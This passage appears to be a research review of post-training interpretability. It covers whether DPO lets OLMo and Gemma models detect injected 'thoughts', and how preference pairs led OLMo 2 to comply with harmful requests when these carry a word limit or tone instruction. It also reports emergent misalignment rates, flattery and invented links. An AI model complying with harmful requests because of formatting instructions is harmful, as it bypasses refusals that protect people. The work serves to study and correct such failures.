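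The search doesn't identify the documents that taught the models these features. The developers haven't published their pretraining data, so the search used part of the Olmo 3 data collection instead. A document can also activate a feature without having helped to create it.

As a partial test, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Training on human-written documents reformatted as answers produced misalignment rates of at most 4.6%, and 32% of answers were incoherent in the run that reached that rate. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents produced rates of up to 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. Documents chosen for one model's feature also produced misalignment in another model.

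Part of the effect came from the rewriting. At the highest learning rate, questions and answers based on random documents led to misalignment rates of 4.0% in Gemma 3 and 3.8% in Gemma 2, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for the chosen documents. The subject matter also seems to contribute, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of model-written wording. That would require comparable questions and answers written by people. Testing whether documents like the chosen ones create the persona features would require pretraining a model without such documents.

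## Which part of preference training lets a model detect changes to its activations

After DPO, a form of preference training, a model can sometimes detect that an experimenter has altered its activations, although DPO isn't meant to teach this. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a series of training runs, each with one component changed, to explain this side effect.

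### The injected-thought test

The test comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025). The experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. On the injection trials, the experimenter steers the model with a concept vector. To make the vector for "bread", Macar and colleagues took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't get the answer from it. A second language model classifies each response by whether the first model claimed to detect an injected thought.

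The detection rate is how often the model claims to notice when there is an injection, and the false-positive rate is how often it does so when there is none. The score is the difference:

$$D = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{injection}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{no injection}).$$

The detection rate and the false positive rate have to be read together, because a model that always says "yes" has a perfect detection rate. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so the 40% is not evidence that it could detect injections.

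$D$ can also be negative. Under the judge's instructions, an incoherent answer counts as a failure to detect. So if a model often says "yes" even without an injection, an injection that garbles some answers pushes the detection rate below the false-positive rate.

Lindsey calls success on such tests "introspective awareness". The model's report must be accurate and depend causally on the internal state it describes, and the model must not have inferred that state from its own earlier output. Lindsey adds that the model should internally represent its own state before reporting on it, but didn't test this directly. Macar and colleagues use "introspection rate" for the share of injections that a model both detects and names correctly. Neither term implies anything about whether the model has experiences.

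Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of Lindsey's trials, and the production models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The base models Lindsey tested had no net success, so the ability seemed to arise after pretraining.

### One step, then one ingredient

To find the step, Macar and colleagues ran the test with 50 concepts on four public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B, from the branch that leads to the Instruct model.

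- The base model often claimed to detect thoughts whether or not there were any.
- The SFT checkpoint did too, and its $D$ was -11.5 points.
- The DPO checkpoint was the first with almost no false positives and some true detections, for a $D$ of +9.8. It still missed about nine injections in ten.
- The final checkpoint, after reinforcement learning, came too late to be the source.

The official DPO run differs from the SFT run in much more than its loss, so Macar and colleagues trained their own small adapters on the SFT checkpoint. The main runs all used the same 5,000 preference pairs from OLMo's public DPO data, the same learning rate, and one pass through the data, or about 625 updates.

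| Training run | $D$, in points | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 | 7.0% |
| Another contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 ± 1.6 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 | 5.8% |
| DPO on the base model, skipping SFT | +8.4 ± 1.4 | 2.4% |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 ± 2.8 | 3.6% |
| SFT on the preferred responses | -13.5 ± 3.6 | 4.6% |
| SFT on the preferred responses, with a KL penalty | -15.6 ± 3.6 | 4.8% |
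| SFT on the rejected responses | -16.2 ± 3.6 | 4.6% |
| DPO with reversed labels | -21.8 ± 3.2 | 1.0% |

The successful runs show that some parts of the training recipe are unnecessary. Removing the reference model reduces detection only slightly, and a loss that targets a fixed margin between the two responses works as well as the DPO loss. Applying DPO directly to the base model, without SFT, also gives a positive score.

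SFT on the preferred responses left the model's score slightly below where it started, so more training on good text doesn't explain DPO's success. Adding a KL penalty didn't help, so staying close to the starting model doesn't explain it either.

Shuffling the labels keeps the DPO loss and both sets of responses but randomizes which response in each pair counts as preferred. The score is then near zero, so training on pairs of responses isn't enough. Reversing the labels keeps them consistent but gives the worst score, so consistent labels aren't enough either. The model has to learn to favour the kind of response originally labelled as preferred over the kind labelled as rejected.

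It isn't obvious what the model learns from preference pairs, because their topic hardly matters. Macar and colleagues divided the data into eight domains. Leaving out any one domain gave scores from +8.3 to +14.2, while training on only one gave scores from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual pairs. Safety had the lowest score even though one might expect it to teach a model how to talk about itself. The model must be learning from something that preferred responses share across coding, maths and ordinary conversation. Training on pairs that differ in only one respect, such as length or unsupported claims, would help identify it.

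The contrast alone isn't sufficient. $\beta$ sets how strongly DPO penalizes drift from the reference model, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 with the same pairs lowered the score to -0.3. The effect was also weak in the other model tested, Gemma3-27B. Starting from the base model, the best of three settings reached +4.6, and the setting that worked best in OLMo gave -4.9. Google's instruct version of Gemma scores +38.2, so most of its ability comes from something these runs didn't reproduce.

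The run with shuffled labels is also a little hard to explain. It ended 12 points above the SFT checkpoint, nearly half of the 26-point gain from proper DPO, even though there was no preference to learn. Macar and colleagues report no repeats with other random seeds, so this may be chance variation between runs. If it is, the smaller gaps in the table are less reliable.

### Sensitivity or caution

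The table is also consistent with DPO not making the model more sensitive to injections. Suppose the model says "yes" whenever an internal score passes a threshold. Without an injection, the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An injection doesn't change the mean but doubles the standard deviation, because some concepts push the score up and others push it down. The results then depend on where the threshold is.

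| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | $D$, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 84.1% | 97.7% | -13.6 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| +2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | +13.6 |

Moving only the threshold changes this toy model's score from clearly negative to clearly positive. The model also reproduces the rough pattern of the experiments if ordinary DPO makes a model more reluctant to say "yes" and reversed DPO makes it less reluctant. The assumed spread is realistic. In the instruct version of Gemma3-27B, 63 of 500 concepts were never detected, while 55 were detected at least 90% of the time.

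For the retrained OLMo models, Macar and colleagues give $D$ without the two rates behind it, so it's unclear how much of the results the threshold explains. There is a hint in the last column of the earlier table, where the model trained by SFT on preferred responses detected and named 4.6% of injected concepts, at least as many as OLMo's official DPO checkpoint, at 3.5%. It failed the test because it also claimed to notice injected thoughts when there were none. Comparing the logits for "yes" and "no" with and without injections, at every possible threshold, would separate a model's sensitivity to injections from its caution about reporting them.

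Some evidence from the same OLMo model is a reason for caution. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the activations or zeroed some of them, instead of adding a concept. When they asked the model whether its activations had been disturbed, DPO made OLMo-3.1-32B more reluctant to say "yes" when uncertain, without lowering its sensitivity. When they disturbed the activations for one of two sentences and asked which, the base model was already above chance, and every later checkpoint scored over 95%.

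In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with nine sentences. With a strong injection at the first layer, the base version of OLMo 3 32B picked out the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 37.7% when they injected at layer 6. A linear probe could find the altered sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights. A disturbance evidently leaves traces even in an untrained network, and pretraining is enough for a model to learn to use them.

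Picking a sentence is easier than judging whether anything happened, because there is always something to compare with, and Rubin and colleagues note that they didn't test yes-or-no detection. Still, these results make it less likely that DPO created the sensitivity from nothing. Results from Gemma's instruct version also suggest that models can detect more injections than they report. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from zero to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false positives. That vector was the same on every trial, so it couldn't indicate whether there was an injection, and that information must already have been in the rest of the network.

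### The circuit in Gemma

Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma3-27B, partly because it has public transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that approximates an MLP layer, using a few active features at a time from a large dictionary. They injected concepts at layer 37 of 62 and studied the layers after it.

The first experiments tested whole layers. On injection trials, replacing layer 45's MLP output with its average from trials without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop of any layer. This MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when its output from an injection run was patched into an ordinary run. Doing the same to attention layers made little difference.

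They describe two groups of features within the MLPs. The later group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "No". In ordinary text, the top gate is active around emphatic uses of the word, as in "can't say no". During the test, this gate is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the experimenter adds the concept vector or subtracts it.

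Macar and colleagues selected the 200 features, or gates, that pushed hardest towards "No". In their "ablation", they gave these gates the values they would have had without an injection, rather than setting them to zero. This turned the gates back up, and detection dropped from 39.5% to 10.1%, a fall of about three-quarters. In the opposite test, they turned the gates down by patching in their values from injection runs during ordinary runs. The model then claimed to detect thoughts up to 25.1% of the time, nearly two-thirds of the rate with a real injection.

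Part of this follows from how the features were chosen, since turning down features that push towards "No" should favour "Yes" on almost any question. The more informative result is that an injection turns them down by itself, far enough to change the answer. Changing the 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" had almost no effect, so the model seems to answer "Yes" mainly because the injection weakens the features that push towards "No".

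The earlier group, the evidence carriers, becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. Some carriers are specific to a concept, such as geological terms for granite, and others respond to things like interjections. Ablating all 441,000 identified carriers, about 7% of the features in the layers searched, cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Patching them all into ordinary runs raised detection only to about 10.5%. Ablating the carriers for the top gate roughly doubled that gate's activity, which supports the idea that they normally suppress it. But the search selected features whose removal raised the gate's activity, so some rise was guaranteed. The controls were features with weak estimated effects, which makes the contrast look sharper than it would with random controls.

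Macar and colleagues compared this circuit in the base and instruct versions of Gemma, which are separated by all of Google's post-training, rather than before and after DPO in the same model. In the base model, the upside-down V is much weaker and no single layer stands out. They suggest that post-training builds the gates. However, they read both models with a transcoder trained on the instruct version, and it may fit the base model less well. The layer results for the base model also can't show much, because that model hardly distinguishes injection trials from others and so has almost no detection to lose.

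Macar and colleagues isolated the effect of DPO in OLMo but traced the circuit in Gemma, and they acknowledge that they didn't identify how post-training produces the change. The tests on whole layers need no transcoder, so one could run them on OLMo's SFT and DPO checkpoints to see whether a layer like Gemma's layer 45 appears after DPO.

The circuit may also look different with other tools. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, object that a transcoder only approximates the model and that a language model is an unreliable judge. They asked three smaller chat models which of ten positions, if any, had received an injected concept, and read the answer from the first token's logits. They found groups of 32 attention heads that influence whether the model reports any position, and one or two later heads that help choose which. Restoring the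 32 heads to their values without an injection suppressed reports even when the later heads still encoded the location. These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that attention layers matter little in Gemma3-27B, because Zou and colleagues selected their heads as a group across several layers, while Macar and colleagues changed one layer at a time. Both studies find a stage that controls whether the model reports anything.

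### A bias towards "yes"

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain raised this objection in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (July 2026), with results first reported in Hahami, Sinha and colleagues' *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025). They injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B at eight layers and five strengths, each time asking either about an injected thought or about something plainly false, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Then they measured how far the injection moved the logits from "no" towards "yes".

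The two questions moved together almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.999 across the 40 combinations. At the first layer and the highest strength, the shift was 3.19 logits for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for the factual ones. The average difference was -0.006. In this model, then, the apparent detection was all bias. (An appendix to the July paper cites the same correlation as proof that the model really is sensitive to injections, which contradicts its main text and doesn't follow.)

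A false-positive rate of zero doesn't rule out a bias towards "yes" that appears only with an injection, because experimenters measure false positives without one. Llama-3.1-8B normally favours "no" on the detection question by 3.96 logits, which makes "yes" about 2% likely if those are the only two answers. Suppose an injection added 5 logits towards "yes" on every question. The chance of "yes" would rise to 74% and $D$ would be 72 points, a strong score, but the model would also start answering "yes" when asked whether people can breathe underwater.

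The false-positive rate also depends on the prompt's wording. Gemma's rate of zero applies to prompts that number the trials from 1 to 10. Macar and colleagues mention that "Trial 30" reliably makes the model claim to detect apples.

Asking unrelated questions during an injection does address the objection. Lindsey did this and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*, did it with two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and found little general bias but some bias on questions that resembled the test. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say that they had. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, and it agreed in 16% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting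 thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than that, so this bias doesn't explain the whole effect, but the raw detection rate overstates it.

Asking *where* the injection was avoids the problem of bias, because a push towards "yes" doesn't favour any particular sentence. In the 2025 study, Llama-3.1-8B found the altered sentence among ten up to 88% of the time, despite failing the yes-or-no version. The sensitivity therefore seems to be real, even though bias undermines the yes-or-no test as a way of measuring it.

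Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that when all trials are either normal or injected, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so those trials can't show which one the model detects. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt itself pushed the model towards a concept and nobody changed the activations. Four open models often labelled these trials as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. This suggests that the models detect unusual states in general, which would still meet some of Lindsey's criteria but is much less than knowing what happened inside the network.

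Macar and colleagues reply to the simplest form of the bias objection, that detection comes from a single direction meaning "yes". If it did, a vector and its opposite could never both trigger detection. To test this, they took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them, and then its opposite. In 23.3% of pairs, both triggered detection. This rules out a single "yes" direction as the whole explanation, but not a bias that any large disturbance would cause. The gates look capable of causing such a bias because they promote "No", respond to the word in all sorts of text, and switch off when an injection pushes in either direction.

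The OLMo experiments have the same gap, because their scores come only from the question about injected thoughts. Contrastive training clearly changed how the models answer that question during an injection. Asking the SFT and DPO checkpoints about breathing underwater, with the same concepts injected at the same strength, would show how much of the change is specific to the question about injected thoughts.

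## Tracing harmful compliance back to the preference data

Macar and colleagues varied DPO's loss and labels to explain a side effect. Researchers can also vary which preference pairs the model trains on. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* to study a safety failure in OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of the OLMo 3 models. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that its SFT checkpoint had refused. Xiao and Aranguri used activations to find the training pairs that seemed responsible, then changed those pairs and ran DPO again.

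### The failure

The prompts combine a harmful request with an instruction about form, such as a word limit or a tone of voice. Both checkpoints refuse the harmful request on its own, but when the instruction is added, the DPO checkpoint often complies while the SFT checkpoint still refuses. In one example, adding a length limit raised the DPO checkpoint's compliance rate from 0% to 95%.

Xiao and Aranguri noticed the pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, and used 120 such prompts from it as a test set. They sampled 100 responses to each prompt and had GPT-5-mini score them for harm. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 showed the same failure more strongly.

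The DPO checkpoint can evidently still refuse, since it refuses the same request when the prompt doesn't specify the form. DPO seems to have created a way to bypass refusal without removing the ability to refuse, much as it left GPT-2's capacity for toxic language in place.

### From activations to training pairs

The method compares two kinds of difference. Let $\bar{\mathbf{h}}(x, y)$ be the SFT checkpoint's average activation over response $y$ to prompt $x$. For 150 prompts $x_k$ that trigger the failure, the behaviour vector is

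$$\mathbf{b} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_k \big[\bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_k, y_k^{\text{DPO}}) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_k, y_k^{\text{SFT}})\big],$$

where the two responses come from the two checkpoints. Each training pair $i$ has a vector of its own, the accepted response minus the rejected one:

$$\mathbf{d}_i = \bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_i, y_i^{+}) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}(x_i, y_i^{-}).$$

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of $\mathbf{d}_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$. A high score means the accepted response differs from the rejected one in the same way as the DPO checkpoint's harmful answers differ from the SFT checkpoint's refusals.

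The SFT checkpoint processes all of these texts, including the ones the DPO checkpoint generated. This puts every vector in the same space, but the method can't show what DPO changed inside the model because it never uses the DPO checkpoint's activations.

To find the 150 prompts, they had another model, Grok 4, write 8,000 harmful requests. They kept a request only if the DPO checkpoint gave a harmful response with an instruction about form but not without it, and the SFT checkpoint gave no harmful response. As a check, they added $\mathbf{b}$ to the SFT checkpoint's activations at layer 20. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that specified a form, but hardly more often with plain ones.

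OLMo 2's DPO data contain about 378,000 pairs. The highest-ranked pairs contain harmful or sexually explicit requests, often with detailed instructions on tone and format, and the accepted response complies while the rejected one refuses. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted response refuses and the rejected one complies, so the dataset rewarded both behaviors. This contradiction probably comes from how the developers built the dataset. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The best answer became the accepted response, and another answer, chosen at random, became the rejected one. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily score a harmful answer above a refusal.

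### Retraining without the suspect pairs

Xiao and Aranguri then edited the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the DPO data | Fall in harmful responses | Maths score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly lower |
| Drop all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change |

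The 30,000 pairs are about 8% of the data. The main text reports that removing them did not worsen over-refusal, but an appendix says that both removing and swapping them slightly increased it.

The 84% isn't directly comparable with the other two figures. Four ways of ranking the pairs each picked out a different set of four source models, and 84% is the result for the most effective set. That set came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 difference vectors separately and takes the highest similarity. Dropping four models also removes much more data. If all 20 had contributed equally, about 37% of pairs would involve at least one of the four.

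Two other methods ranked the pairs for comparison. A language-model judge, GPT-5-mini, scored how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. A gradient method called LESS estimated which pairs would push the model's weights towards the harmful answers. With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe reduced harmful responses the most. With 3,000 removed, the smallest number tested, both alternatives did better than the probe. Perhaps the probe did worse there because averaging 150 cases into one vector blurs the most extreme examples.

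The probe was also the cheapest to run. Ranking the full dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. However, the $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which involved scoring 3.2 million responses with GPT-5-mini (100 responses to each of 8,000 requests, with and without an instruction about form, from two checkpoints). The judge's $500 covered about 756,000 scores, so at the same price per score, building the probe would cost about $2,100. The gradient method shares that expense because it uses the same 150 prompts, but the judge doesn't. For one behaviour in one dataset, the judge may well be the cheapest of the three overall.

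### What retraining proves

Steering with $\mathbf{b}$ can make the SFT checkpoint comply with harmful requests, but that result doesn't identify which data were responsible. Retraining tests the data directly, because the runs differ only in which preference pairs are removed. Removing the top-ranked pairs reduced harmful compliance more than removing the same number at random, so those pairs contributed to it.

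The percentages don't measure how much of the failure the pairs caused. Swapping labels turns 30,000 examples that reward compliance into examples that reward refusal, which would probably make a model refuse more regardless of what caused its failure. Even removing the pairs has some of this effect, since it leaves fewer pairs to counteract those that reward refusal.

Retraining also doesn't explain why the instruction about form matters. The model may have learned to follow detailed instructions even when it would otherwise refuse, since many of the top-ranked pairs contain such instructions. But when Xiao and Aranguri had the judge score instruction-following as well as toxicity, removing the pairs it picked worked no better. One could test the explanation by removing equal numbers of harmful pairs with and without detailed instructions. Patching activations between the SFT and DPO checkpoints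 on the same request would show whether the DPO checkpoint still represents the request as harmful when it complies.

Another gap is that a ranking of preference pairs always has a top and a bottom, whatever the dataset teaches overall. *Where do LLM values come from*, a study of OLMo 3, points out that finding the pairs that reward compliance doesn't explain why the pairs that reward refusal didn't outweigh them. Explaining that requires predicting what a model will learn from the whole dataset.

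### Predicting a change in values

Sun, Conmy and Engels attempted such a prediction for OLMo 3 7B Instruct in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, which has a longer follow-up, *Where do LLM values come from*. They used a test of 43,960 questions, each of which sets two values from a list of 265 against each other. A judge model rated every answer on a scale for both values, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the ratings into one score per value. Scores for safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Reinforcement learning changed little.

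They then tried to predict the changes under DPO from the SFT model and the preference pairs alone. For each value they built a direction $\mathbf{v}$ from example responses, and averaged its dot product with the difference vectors of the $N$ pairs:

$$\text{predicted change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{d}_i^\top \mathbf{v}.$$

Only the order of the predictions matters, because a direction can have a large component that any dataset would share. The predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 is a perfect match.

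Most of the change was a fall in refusal. For many safety-related values, the example answers that favour the value most strongly are refusals, so a model's scores on all of these values fall when it refuses less. Sun, Conmy and Engels conclude that their method is probably just detecting this simpler change. The follow-up test used no refusals as example answers. The predictions still did better than chance in many cases, but the write-up describes the overall results as "somewhat inconclusive".

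The follow-up also found a case in which the method predicted the wrong direction of change. DPO on a public harmlessness dataset made the model less safe, although the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones. The suggested reason is that even the preferred responses were less safe than what the model would have written by itself. The difference between the two training responses doesn't account for the model's own answer, and it gave the wrong prediction here, as it did for OLMo 3's remarks about tests.

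The model's starting point also seems to affect how much DPO changes its values. When the researchers ran DPO on 16,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the model's values changed less than when they reversed the labels on the same pairs. The reversed pairs push the model towards safety, which SFT had already taught it, and strengthening that tendency is apparently easier than undoing it.

### Auditing a whole preference dataset

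In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made predictions about hundreds of concepts instead of a fixed list of values, then tried to control which of those concepts the model would learn. Most of the work used Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. The team works at Goodfire, which is building the techniques into a product.

They ran the pairs through a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on Dolci's SFT data and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features fired on each response. They grouped the features into 814 clusters and the pairs into 512 topics, then looked within each topic for feature clusters that fired more on the accepted or the rejected responses. They grouped the pairs by topic without using which response was accepted, so the grouping itself doesn't create these differences.

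The predictions accounted for 90% of the variance across feature clusters in how the model's responses changed after DPO ($R^2 = 0.9$). A more specific version, which predicts changes in responses to one type of prompt, reached 0.58. Some of these prompt types make up only about 0.1% of the data. The 0.9 is impressive, but the test prompts came from Dolci itself, so it measures how well the method predicts behaviour on familiar prompts. The paper places the autoencoder at layer 24 in the main text but at layer 20 in an appendix.

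The search found pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests, many of them framed as fiction. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO made models refuse fewer harmful requests in all four cases they tried. Three cases used Dolci, and the fourth used a 70-billion-parameter Llama with the older Tulu 3 data. Refusals of harmless requests also fell. This fits the result for values, since both studies find that DPO on this kind of data lowers refusal in general. Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed OLMo, says its release of the individual pairs, checkpoints and recipes made it possible to trace the problem.

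### Four ways to stop a model learning something

Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward behind DPO as a sum of terms, one for each concept that the preferences favour, and try to cancel the unwanted term. Let $A_u(y)$ be the rise in the log-probability of response $y$ when a prompt or a steering vector pushes the starting model towards an unwanted concept $u$. With $\Delta A_u$ for the accepted response's value minus the rejected one's, the loss becomes

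$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y^+) - g_\theta(y^-)\,] + \lambda\,\Delta A_u\big).$$

At the start of training, the bracket is zero and the weight on a pair's update is $1 - \sigma(0) = 0.5$. If the concept already explains the preference, so that $\lambda\,\Delta A_u = 2$, the weight falls to $1 - \sigma(2) \approx 0.12$, and the pair contributes about a quarter as much to training.

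To test the idea, they planted five traits in the training data: constant mentions of goblins, cheerfulness, avoidance of conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680) with new ones in which only the accepted response showed the trait. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to ordinary benchmark questions. They then repeated DPO with four interventions. They also tried these interventions on the loss of refusals, with varying success.

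| Intervention | What it changes during DPO | Planted traits | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | The prompt asks for the trait, and users later leave that request out | Reduced | No consistent gain |
| Activation steering | The experimenter adds the trait's direction to the activations | Reduced | Helped after a redesign |
| Data filtering | Training skips words or pairs that show the trait | Reduced, but less reliably for diffuse traits | Limited to blocking what the data teach |
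| Reward shaping | The reward loses points for the trait | Reduced | Most consistent gain |

The planted traits are a fairly easy test. GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted pairs and the examples that defined each trait's direction, and the directions identified the traits almost perfectly on new prompts. The researchers also knew which traits to look for. They didn't test removing whole pairs for the planted traits, since removing exactly the planted pairs would just restore ordinary training.

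Harmful compliance is more realistic because nobody planted it. Reward shaping raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's gain on other benchmarks, and a larger weight on the correction raised refusals further. Steering towards refusal on the accepted responses worked poorly. A model trained that way became less sensitive to the refusal direction, which suggests training had compensated for the steering, an effect Drake and Eberstadt proposed in their work on emergent misalignment. Steering on the rejected responses, where the data penalise refusals, worked better.

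The method assumes that concepts are independent, but often they aren't. When Bhalla and colleagues targeted one formatting habit, such as bold text, most interventions also reduced others, such as tables and emojis. Corrections based on sparse autoencoder features were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning four narrow behaviours found by the search, including flattery in response to dubious physics and invented web links on sensitive subjects. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

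### When the cause isn't in the pairs

One of the narrow behaviours was writing a strange genre of fan fiction. DPO made the model more likely to write it even after the researchers removed the matching preference pairs. They found a much larger cluster of such stories in OLMo's SFT data, so DPO may have been amplifying something the model had learned earlier. Auditing only one stage's data can miss a cause in a previous stage.

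Filtering the SFT data may not be enough either. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained small adapters on 25,000 of OLMo 3's SFT examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, including a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with a judge, probes, a gradient method and variants of Xiao and Aranguri's activation method. Removing the top 10% or 25% and retraining rarely did more than removing examples at random.

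Training on coding problems alone produced most of the behaviours. The main exception was refusal, which didn't increase at all. Adding back the examples ranked highest for refusal restored it. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already picked up most of the behaviours before SFT, as part of an assistant role, but had to be taught to refuse.

The ranking methods can work, as Rosser and Lee showed in a control experiment. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. Removing half of the data at random lowered this to 13.9%, while filtering with the activation method lowered it to 6.1% and filtering with the judge lowered it to zero. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also apply data attribution to emergent misalignment. By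 contrast with Rosser and Lee, Xiao and Aranguri found that the activation method beat the judge on 30,000 pairs, so the best method probably depends on the behaviour and the data. OLMo 2's harmful compliance may have been unusually easy to trace because it concerned refusal and appeared during a single alignment step.
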